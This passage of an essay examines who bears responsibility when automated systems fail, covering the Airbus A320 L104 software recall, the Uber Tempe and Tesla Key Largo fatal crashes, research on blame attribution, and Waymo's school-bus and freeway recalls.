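Part of an aircraft's protection against radiation is in its software, and it covers only the data that somebody decided to protect. Changing the software can therefore make the aircraft vulnerable, even though the same particles pass through the same chips. Suppose the tank controller's developer keeps three copies of the daytime stopping level, then adds a lower level for the night and stores it only once. The three copies still protect the daytime level, but a single flipped bit in the night level can now flood the stairwell.

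Daniels suspects that something similar happened with L104. He guesses that it added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that its developers did not keep spare copies of the critical data. Ladkin considered two explanations. L104 might have come with hardware more sensitive to radiation, or might have contained a new action that depended on data a particle could corrupt. He favoured neither, and was puzzled that EASA spoke of replacing computers if the problem was only in the software.

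Airbus's instructions make the hardware explanation less likely. On aircraft with the right equipment, mechanics could load L103+ into the computers already installed, and Airbus asked for replacement computers where they could not. It also said that no earlier software for the ELAC B had the weakness. This suggests that the weakness came with the new software, though it does not show that Daniels is right about the missing copies.

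*Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* (Al Jazeera, 2025) reports that Thales told Reuters its computer met Airbus's specifications and that software outside Thales's responsibility supported the function in question. Thales did not say who was responsible for that software. *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (Daniels, 2025) quotes a message in which Ladkin found it astonishing that "they", "whoever 'they' is", had got the system right and then got it wrong while developing it further.

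The statement may well be true, but it leaves most of the matter unresolved. Ariane 5's guidance units also met their specification, and Thales vouched only for the computer, not for its combination with the program. EASA lists Airbus as holding the design approval for the whole aircraft, so Airbus had the authority to combine the parts and the duty to check they were safe together.

### Can software malfunction?

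If a particle did upset the computer, people can disagree about whether the software malfunctioned or only the hardware did. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) argue that software cannot malfunction in a strict sense. They first distinguish a *type*, such as a model of camera, from its *tokens*, the individual cameras. They then separate two ways of malfunctioning.

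A token *dysfunctions* when it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth usually works but sometimes fails, unlike normal motors of its type. A product *misfunctions* when it does its job but also causes an avoidable harmful side effect. One model of film camera took good pictures but overheated and could burn the user. A petrol car's pollution is also a harmful side effect, but it is not a misfunction, because a petrol engine cannot run without polluting.

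Every copy of a program contains the same instructions, so no copy can be less reliable than the others unless the hardware is faulty. Floridi and colleagues therefore conclude that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction. It also cannot misfunction on its own, because there is no normal copy to compare it with. In 2008, every copy of an update to the game *EVE Online* used a file with the same name as one that Windows needed to start, and thousands of computers would not start afterwards.

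They do accept that a type of software can misfunction by producing a side effect, but only in comparison with a similar program that does the same job without it. Even then, they trace the side effect to a mistake in the specification or design. They judge a program that adds two numbers correctly to be working, even if its programmer meant it to multiply them. In their view, so-called software malfunctions are typically design errors "for which only the designer can be deemed responsible".

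Like *Software Never Fails*, this treats the finished code as the design. The claim seems less strange once applied to physical products, as Floridi and colleagues do. If every pen of a certain model writes badly, they call the model badly designed and do not say that each pen dysfunctions. For them, software differs because its copies do not wear out or vary in manufacture, which safety engineers already accept. But responsibility need not rest with one designer. Floridi and colleagues discuss a correct program that fails because of a bug in the *compiler*, the software that translates it into machine instructions. The fault then lies in the compiler, which other people wrote.

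L104 fits Floridi and colleagues' idea of a misfunctioning type fairly well. It presumably worked normally on thousands of flights. If Airbus is right, it also allowed a particle to move the elevators, while L103+ did the same basic job in the same computers without that weakness. EASA's ban gave airlines a strong reason not to use L104. The individual computer on flight 1230 would also have dysfunctioned, because it behaved worse than other computers running L104 that day, and Floridi and colleagues would attribute that to its hardware. The upset would then have required both a hardware fault and a design error, so sorting failures into one or the other would miss half the explanation.

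### Complete control and self-contained software

De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument because it depends on two assumptions that they think do not fit how people now build and run software. The first, "complete control", is that software engineers fully determine what a machine does by writing its program. The second, "self-containedness", is that the program is complete and does not depend on anything else. They find both assumptions throughout the software engineering literature.

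They argue against the idea of complete control because software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault. This is a good reason to be careful about blaming engineers, but it does not show that the faults are not design errors, because engineers can make errors that no available method would have revealed.

Their objection to self-containedness is more fundamental. Many people contribute to making and running a modern program, so its performance can vary without a hardware failure or a design error. For example, an office program relies on an operating system and on shared code that other companies update after its developer has finished. Two copies may start to behave differently because one customer installed the updates in a different order, even if each update was reasonable by itself. Floridi and colleagues could call this a design error in the combined system, but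 often nobody designed the combination. In a summary of the paper, de Haas says questions about what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it generally have no single, clear answer.

De Haas has since defended a different account of what a program is for. According to the PhilPeople abstract of his 2026 paper *An intentionalist understanding of software functions*, an object's function depends on the effect its designer intended. By that standard, the program that should have multiplied has failed to perform its function, and people can say so without first deciding whose fault it was.

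The A320 supports only part of this reply. L104 alone did not determine how the machines running it behaved, since the same program was flying on thousands of aircraft when one of them pitched down. But Floridi and colleagues had already excluded hardware failures, so the case does not refute them. Airliner software is also more tightly controlled than software on an office computer. Airbus specified which version could run in which computer on which aircraft, and airlines had to follow its instructions. Engineers still cannot control cosmic rays, but these restrictions make it harder for the manufacturer to argue that too many other people were involved.

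The two views imply different responsibilities for engineers. De Haas and Houkes point out that if every failure that is not a hardware fault is a design error, software engineers have wider responsibilities than the makers of other products. On their own view, responsibility may be spread among many people, and some failures may be nobody's fault. What an engineer should have done in a particular case depends more on what people in that job knew and could have done than on which view is right.

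### A duty that engineers already knew

Single-event upsets were a known problem by 2025. Ladkin points out that an international conference on fault-tolerant computing began in 1971. Daniels notes that by the time of the recall, designers also had official guidance on upsets from an aviation standards body (2011), the FAA (2016) and EASA (2018). Daniels, who co-wrote the main standard for aviation software, was surprised that the JetBlue upset came so soon after the release of L104. He took this as a sign that upsets are fairly common but that most aircraft systems cope with them.

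The Therac-25's programmer may deserve some allowance because race conditions are hard to find, but the developers of L104 could not claim ignorance of flipped bits. SIDC describes the vulnerability as one "not fully considered in the original certification", but the previous version of the software apparently did not have it, so the original certification does not explain it. A tester could have checked for the weakness without waiting for a cosmic ray, by changing a stored bit on purpose and watching what the computer did.

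If the suspected cause is right, the claim that a computer does only what it is told is false for flight 1230. The program would have stored one number and read back another or, if the particle struck an instruction, the processor may have carried out one that nobody wrote. The conclusion people draw from the claim, that somebody made a mistake, could still be correct, because somebody either decided how much to protect the computer against flipped bits or failed to consider the question.

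Nobody outside the investigation can yet say who that was. If Airbus's requirements included protection and the programmers left it out, L104 had a bug. If the requirements for the new function did not cover upsets, the programmers may have followed their specification exactly, and the engineers who wrote it bear more of the responsibility. In either case, Airbus was responsible for the final check.

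Airbus acted quickly, ordering the recall 29 days after an incident that killed nobody and before the NTSB had reached any conclusion. AECL, by contrast, kept telling hospitals that its machine could not be at fault. The recall repaired the aircraft, but accountability also includes explaining what happened. In May 2026 Daniels wrote that Airbus had released no further information, so engineers at other companies still have to guess what mistake to avoid.

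## Uber and Tesla: blaming the person who was meant to watch

Boeing counted on two trained pilots to correct MCAS, while companies that test or sell automated cars have often counted on one person in the driver's seat. In two fatal crashes, that person was not looking at the road. After the first, in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. A jury found the driver in the second, in Florida in 2019, twice as responsible as Tesla, but still awarded $243 million against the company.

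### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was in the driver's seat to take over if the automation failed.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's logs to reconstruct how the software classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go:

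| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along that lane and not moving by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
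| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a "goal" typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. The sensors tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds as she crossed, but the software repeatedly started over as if she were a new object. The software also had no goal for crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted such a path only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

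The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. During that second the software checked the hazard, and Vasquez could take over, but the software did not alert her. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

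Removing the delay would not have prevented the collision by itself. With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Uber limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared and let the braking increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the limit. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking at once within those limits would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Police found that the brakes could slow the car at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, more than Uber allowed, which would just have stopped it in time if the brakes had reached full force instantly.

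The car recorded no sensor or system failures during the trip. Its labels for Herzberg probably came from a learned component, so nobody had instructed it to classify her as a vehicle. But people had decided that it should disregard her earlier positions whenever the label changed.

### What Uber told its operators but not its software

Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crossings. Its operators met them routinely, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them. Its test cars had driven about 50,000 times along the route where Herzberg died. Uber had therefore warned its operators about these pedestrians but had not made handling them a requirement for the software.

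Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's conversion switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no way to resolve conflicting braking commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors, and found that with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Like AECL, Uber had removed an interlock without fully replacing it. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had changed its radars' frequency,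 worked out with Volvo which system should take priority, and switched Volvo's braking back on.

Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars. Until autumn 2017, that operator recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the job to the driver, who used a simpler tablet, and this let Uber run more cars. The NTSB points out that the driver had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and that a second operator might have noticed the danger or reminded the driver to pay attention.

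Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they still caught 18 operators using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked recordings of Vasquez, who had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department.

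### One guilty plea

The camera showed Vasquez looking down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She last looked down six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left.

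Vasquez told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its records showed no activity. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers later said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she had been looking at an Uber messaging program on her work phone.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, published by the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone in the operator's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The NTSB's timings suggest that an operator who was already watching would not have had to respond instantly. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the street lights were bright enough to show Herzberg. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped in time.

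The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. The agency states that it does not assign fault or blame, but a reader could easily take "probable cause" to mean blame.

Prosecutors did have to assign blame. The prosecutors' office in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. She gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought Uber had committed no crime or thought nobody could prove one. She recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

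In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the court. Her lawyer replied that, without a second employee in the car, it was "not a question of if but when" a crash would happen. That is a fair description of the fleet, since one of Uber's many operators was bound to look away at a bad moment eventually, but it does not explain why Vasquez had a show playing. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and closed its Arizona test programme.

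### Why people supervise reliable machines badly

Psychologists had explained long before 2018 why this kind of supervision tends to fail. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers do not know how to automate.

One job left to the operator is monitoring. Bainbridge cited research on vigilance showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Another job is taking over when something goes wrong. By then the operator's skills may have faded through lack of practice, and the situation is likely to be unusual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene.

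Engineers call the resulting lapse *automation complacency*, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, typically because it seldom fails. The NTSB cites a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, in which people flew a simple simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it varied. People whose only task was monitoring caught nearly all the failures, which counts against Uber's decision to give the driver a second job.

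Better software can lead to more crashes if it makes drivers less watchful. Suppose a car's software makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a million miles and drivers correct 95 of them, leaving five crashes. The developer then improves the software until it makes only ten mistakes in the same distance, but drivers now trust it so much that they correct only four, leaving six crashes.

Warnings help only up to a point. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, published a study of 14 people who drove Teslas for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention, or roughly one every three miles. They learned to respond faster but kept doing other things between warnings. The sample was small, but designers should worry about drivers learning to stop the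 warnings without watching the road.

The research does not fully explain what Vasquez did. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency, but her television show began at 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Boredom during that trip therefore cannot have led her to start it. Boredom on earlier trips may have, since she had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Unlike mind-wandering, which is mostly involuntary, starting a show before work is a choice, even if months of uneventful driving made it seem harmless.

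### A stop sign in the Florida Keys

Autopilot can keep a car in its lane and adjust its speed to the traffic, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was using it to drive home along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he was doing about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a Chevrolet parked on the far side. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

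McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely. Judge Beth Bloom ruled before the trial that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). She dismissed a claim that the car had a manufacturing defect, which would have meant that it differed from its design, so the trial was about the design itself and the warnings that came with the car.

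The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should not have worked on that road, that it should have done more to make McGee pay attention, and that the car should have braked for an obstacle outside its lane.

In its instructions, Tesla told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or cross traffic, but the software let them turn it on elsewhere. Like Uber, Tesla had told the driver about a limit without building it into the program. Uber's test software could at least be switched on only along routes the company had mapped, though that is easier for a small test fleet than for cars sold to the public.

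Autopilot checked for attention by sensing small forces on the steering wheel, and some owners defeated this check by wedging an orange or a water bottle in the wheel. A driver who ignored its warnings received a "strikeout", which disabled the system until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that McGee collected 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the day of the crash. This was perhaps the plaintiffs' best evidence, because it showed that the car had repeatedly detected his inattention. One of their experts thought that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called that speculation, and McGee might have reached for his phone on the floor even if he had been steering himself.

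The plaintiffs also cited Tesla's marketing. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had talked of "superhuman sensors" and predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. In a 2016 video, which later turned out to be staged, Tesla stated that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Such statements matter under Florida law, because one test of a defective design is whether a product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. They also bear on what the driver thought the job was, since a person who has been told that a system barely needs supervision has a better excuse for supervising it badly.

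In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that Musk had been describing future cars and that McGee had never read the warnings in his own car. It blamed McGee alone, arguing that no car made in 2019 would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator. It also objected that the plaintiffs' experts had not identified a comparable 2019 car with "all of those features". But Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, already had two of the three, since it worked only on mapped divided highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking.

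Tesla's argument is stronger on the third feature. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, warns that cars designed to brake for objects outside their lane would sometimes brake for nothing and might be hit from behind. Uber had delayed its car's braking because of the same problem.

### The award and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla owed only its share of those sums, but all of the punitive damages:

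| | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

McGee's 67 per cent of the losses is about $86 million, but the verdict does not require him to pay it because he was not a defendant. He had settled separately for an undisclosed sum. The percentages describe who was responsible for the crash, but they are a poor guide to who pays. More than four-fifths of what Tesla was ordered to pay is punitive damages for its own conduct.

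Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. Tesla had argued in its earlier motion that the punitive damages should not exceed the compensation, for a total of about $85 million.

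The Chamber of Commerce calls the verdict an "innovation tax" that will discourage companies from adding safety features. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). Both effects are plausible. But the features the plaintiffs wanted were mostly restrictions on Autopilot, so a company could respond to this verdict by adding them and keeping the system. Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported on 9 November that Tesla was still urging the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash. The court had not ruled by then.

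### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the system and its makers. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

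One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for which the control-room staff received much of the blame. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, had stalled the aircraft.

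The criminal case over Herzberg's death follows Elish's pattern closely. Uber chose the braking limits, switched off Volvo's system, removed the second operator and seldom checked the recordings, but only Vasquez was convicted. By removing the other safeguards, Uber had also made preventing a crash depend more heavily on her. If a supervisor's lapse is predictable, relying on that supervisor alone is a design decision made by someone else.

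But Vasquez had more control than Elish's idea suggests. Unlike the Three Mile Island staff, who had misleading instruments, she had working brakes, a clear view and enough time. She had accepted pay and three weeks of training for a job that consisted mainly of watching the road, and she clearly breached her duty to do it. Pedestrians had no say in whether she watched, and a rule that excused every inattentive supervisor because inattention is natural would leave them with no protection when the software failed.

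McGee had just as much of a duty to watch the road, and he added to the danger by speeding. He had less training than Vasquez and, if the plaintiffs are right, had been misled about what Autopilot could do. But drivers don't need training to know that searching the floor at 62 mph is dangerous.

Still, a supervisor's guilt does not reduce what the company owed. Vasquez could deserve her conviction and Uber could deserve one too, because blame is not a fixed amount. The Florida jury had to divide fault into percentages that added up to 100, which makes every point against McGee look like a point in Tesla's favour. The punitive damages avoided this because they depended on Tesla's own conduct, not on how it compared with McGee's.

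### Experiments on who gets the blame

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020) tested whether people excuse the machine. Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants to judge invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. In some crashes, only the second driver made a mistake, by overriding a main driver who was acting correctly. In others, the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it.

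When only one driver was at fault, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine were both at fault, they blamed the machine less. Both were at fault in the Tempe crash, because the software made a mistake that the operator failed to correct. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggested that national safety rules might work better.

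The Florida verdict only partly supports this. The jurors put more of the responsibility on McGee, but they also penalized Tesla heavily, with $200 million in punitive damages. They had heard evidence about how Tesla designed and advertised Autopilot, whereas the participants in the experiments read short stories about a car. An earlier jury had cleared Tesla entirely in a case where the driver had been drinking. Two verdicts are too few to test a theory, but they suggest that juries consider the particular driver and what they learn about the company.

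Other experiments have found that people judge machines more harshly. Peng Liu and Yong Du's *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022) reports four experiments in which 1,045 people read about crashes caused by either the human or the automation in a partly automated car. They blamed the automation and its creators more than a human who caused an equivalent crash, and thought victims of the automation's crashes should receive more compensation. This conflicts with Awad and colleagues' result for crashes where only one driver was at fault, but not with their main finding, which concerns crashes where both drivers were at fault.

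Niek Beckers and colleagues looked more directly at Elish's worry in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022). Their participants recognised that automation made a driver less able to prevent the crash, but still mainly blamed the driver. So explaining automation complacency to a jury may not change whom it blames.

When there is no supervising driver to blame, people seem to blame the company. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues asked more than 5,000 people about crashes in which a self-driving car was not at fault. Participants held the car's maker more liable than the maker of an ordinary car in the same position, apparently because they could more easily imagine how the self-driving car might have avoided the crash.

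## Waymo cars and AI coding agents: behaviour that nobody wrote

A Waymo robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so when one breaks the law, prosecutors have no inattentive supervisor to charge. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, builds the software, owns the cars and runs the service, so it is fairly clear which company has to answer for what a car does. But much of the car's behaviour comes from training, which makes it harder to say what anyone told it to do.

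### What people tell a learned system

The programmer of the water tank controller wrote its behaviour directly, including the line that was wrong. The developer of a learned system instead chooses an *objective*, a formula that scores what the system does, and collects training data, the examples on which the formula scores it. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to raise the score. A large model has billions of these numbers. The processor uses them exactly as stored, but they do not form rules that an engineer could read and compare with a specification.

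After training, people can give some systems written instructions, such as a request typed to a chatbot. They also set *permissions*, which determine the files, accounts and machines the system can reach. One company may train the model while another builds a product around it, a customer types the request, and an administrator decides which passwords the system gets.

None of this lists the resulting behaviour. Samuel would have said that the behaviour still follows from what people put in, and in a sense it does. But Turing's point about surprise applies more strongly here, because nobody can work through billions of numbers to see what follows from them.

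### A high score for the wrong rule

A system can do very well on its objective and still miss what its developer wanted. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 recorded encounters to train a car to handle buses stopped at the roadside. In 990, the bus is a city bus, and a careful driver would pause and then pass it. In the other ten, it is a school bus loading children, and a careful driver would wait. The objective gives the car one point each time it does what the careful driver would do.

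Training might produce either of two rules. Under the first, the car pauses and then passes every bus. Under the second, it waits for anything that looks like a school bus, including all ten school buses and, by mistake, 20 of the city buses.

| | Pass every bus | Wait for anything like a school bus |
|---|---|---|
| City buses handled correctly | 990 of 990 | 970 of 990 |
| School buses handled correctly | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
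| Score at one point each | 990 | 980 |
| Score if each illegal pass also costs 100 points | −10 | 980 |

On the one-point score, training favours the first rule, which scores 99 per cent against 98 for the second, although a car that follows it will drive past every school bus it meets. The developer would gladly have accepted 20 needless waits to keep the children safe, but the objective counts a needless wait and an illegal pass as equally bad. With a penalty of 100 points for each illegal pass, the second rule scores higher.

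The penalty works only because the recordings include school buses. If they didn't, the penalty would never apply, and the first rule would win again, by 990 to 970. So even if the training code has no bugs, the mistake can be in the objective or in the data, and correcting one does not correct the other.

### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for school buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

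According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This design became a problem when a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and moved off. Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September and linked 12 citations to the fault, but no collisions. Its engineers found the cause in October, and by 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected cars.

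This was a bug, since the software did something its makers did not intend. Two requirements conflicted, as they had in MCAS. It is sensible to get out of a bus's way and to stay put while children board, but the software sometimes gave the wrong requirement priority. The repair changed that ranking. The fault appeared after an update to a different function, which may also be what happened with Airbus's L104.

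Training may also have contributed, but it is unclear from the filing whether the new prediction method was a retrained model or rewritten code. Either way, Waymo had a good chance of catching the fault before release. School buses are common, the law on them is clear, and a simulated encounter with one is an obvious test to repeat whenever the prediction software changes. But the fault appeared only in certain circumstances, so a few tests could have missed it.

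The violations continued after the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. By early January the district knew of 20 violations that school year, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

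On 12 January 2026 a Waymo again passed a stopped school bus, apparently for a different reason. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty car that first stopped correctly for a bus picking up pupils in Austin. The car sent a human remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

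In this case a person did tell the car something false. The car's rule about school buses may have been good by then, but the car, like MCAS, acted on a bad input. Elish would expect the worker in Michigan to take the blame. The worker did make a serious mistake, but Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer was enough to send a car past a loading school bus. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published this account in March.

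### Cars in a closed freeway lane

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. On 18 May 2026 seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo suspended freeway rides, recalled all 3,871 vehicles in its fleet, and began returning to freeways in July with updated software.

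In November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On another freeway, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic while a crew cleared debris, and several officers had to block it with their cruisers. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and its cars had hit nothing there. It also suspended freeway rides in its other cities.

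According to the recall filing in June, the cars may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. If a car swerves into a closed lane to avoid something less dangerous, the software has ranked two requirements wrongly, as it did with the school buses.

A failure to recognise the zone is more likely to come from a gap in training. "Do not enter a closed lane" is a clear requirement that a programmer could write in one line. But the car has to learn from examples what a closed lane looks like, and road crews mark closures with many arrangements of cones, barrels, signs and parked trucks. A reviewer cannot find such a gap by reading the code, because no line is missing. Testers can try the car on new closures, but a pass shows only that it can handle similar ones.

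Waymo's repair may have worked only for closures that resembled those in May, which would explain the failures in November. This is a guess, since Waymo's statement gave no technical cause. When the car tried to pass the patrol cars, it may not have recognised that the officers were holding traffic back, or Waymo may never have required it to respond to that.

Which of these is right matters less for blame, because by November Waymo could no longer treat the danger as a surprise. The DMV stressed that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action. The DMV's order has no end date, and the department will consider lifting it only after Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Rules the DMV adopted in April allow it to restrict part of a company's service in this way and allow police to cite the company for its cars' traffic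 violations.

### What "82 per cent fewer injury crashes" covers

Waymo's cars seem to be much safer on average than human drivers. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same miles, Fortune reported that November.

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo explained the company's method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), which covered an earlier 56.7 million miles. They counted crashes in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of fault, and divided the total by the distance driven. They calculated the human rate from police crash records and mileage in the same areas, weighted towards where Waymo's cars drive, and adjusted it for unreported injury crashes.

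This is a much fairer comparison than one with the national average, which includes rural roads where Waymo does not operate. But Waymo carried out the analysis itself, and the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so Waymo's cars could beat it and still do worse than a careful person. Deaths are also too rare for a firm conclusion. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three in 270 million. Because Waymo's freeway service was new, most of the miles were probably on ordinary streets, so the figure is weak evidence about freeways.

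The number of crashes can also rise while the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found a falling crash rate per million miles in federal data, although accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars.

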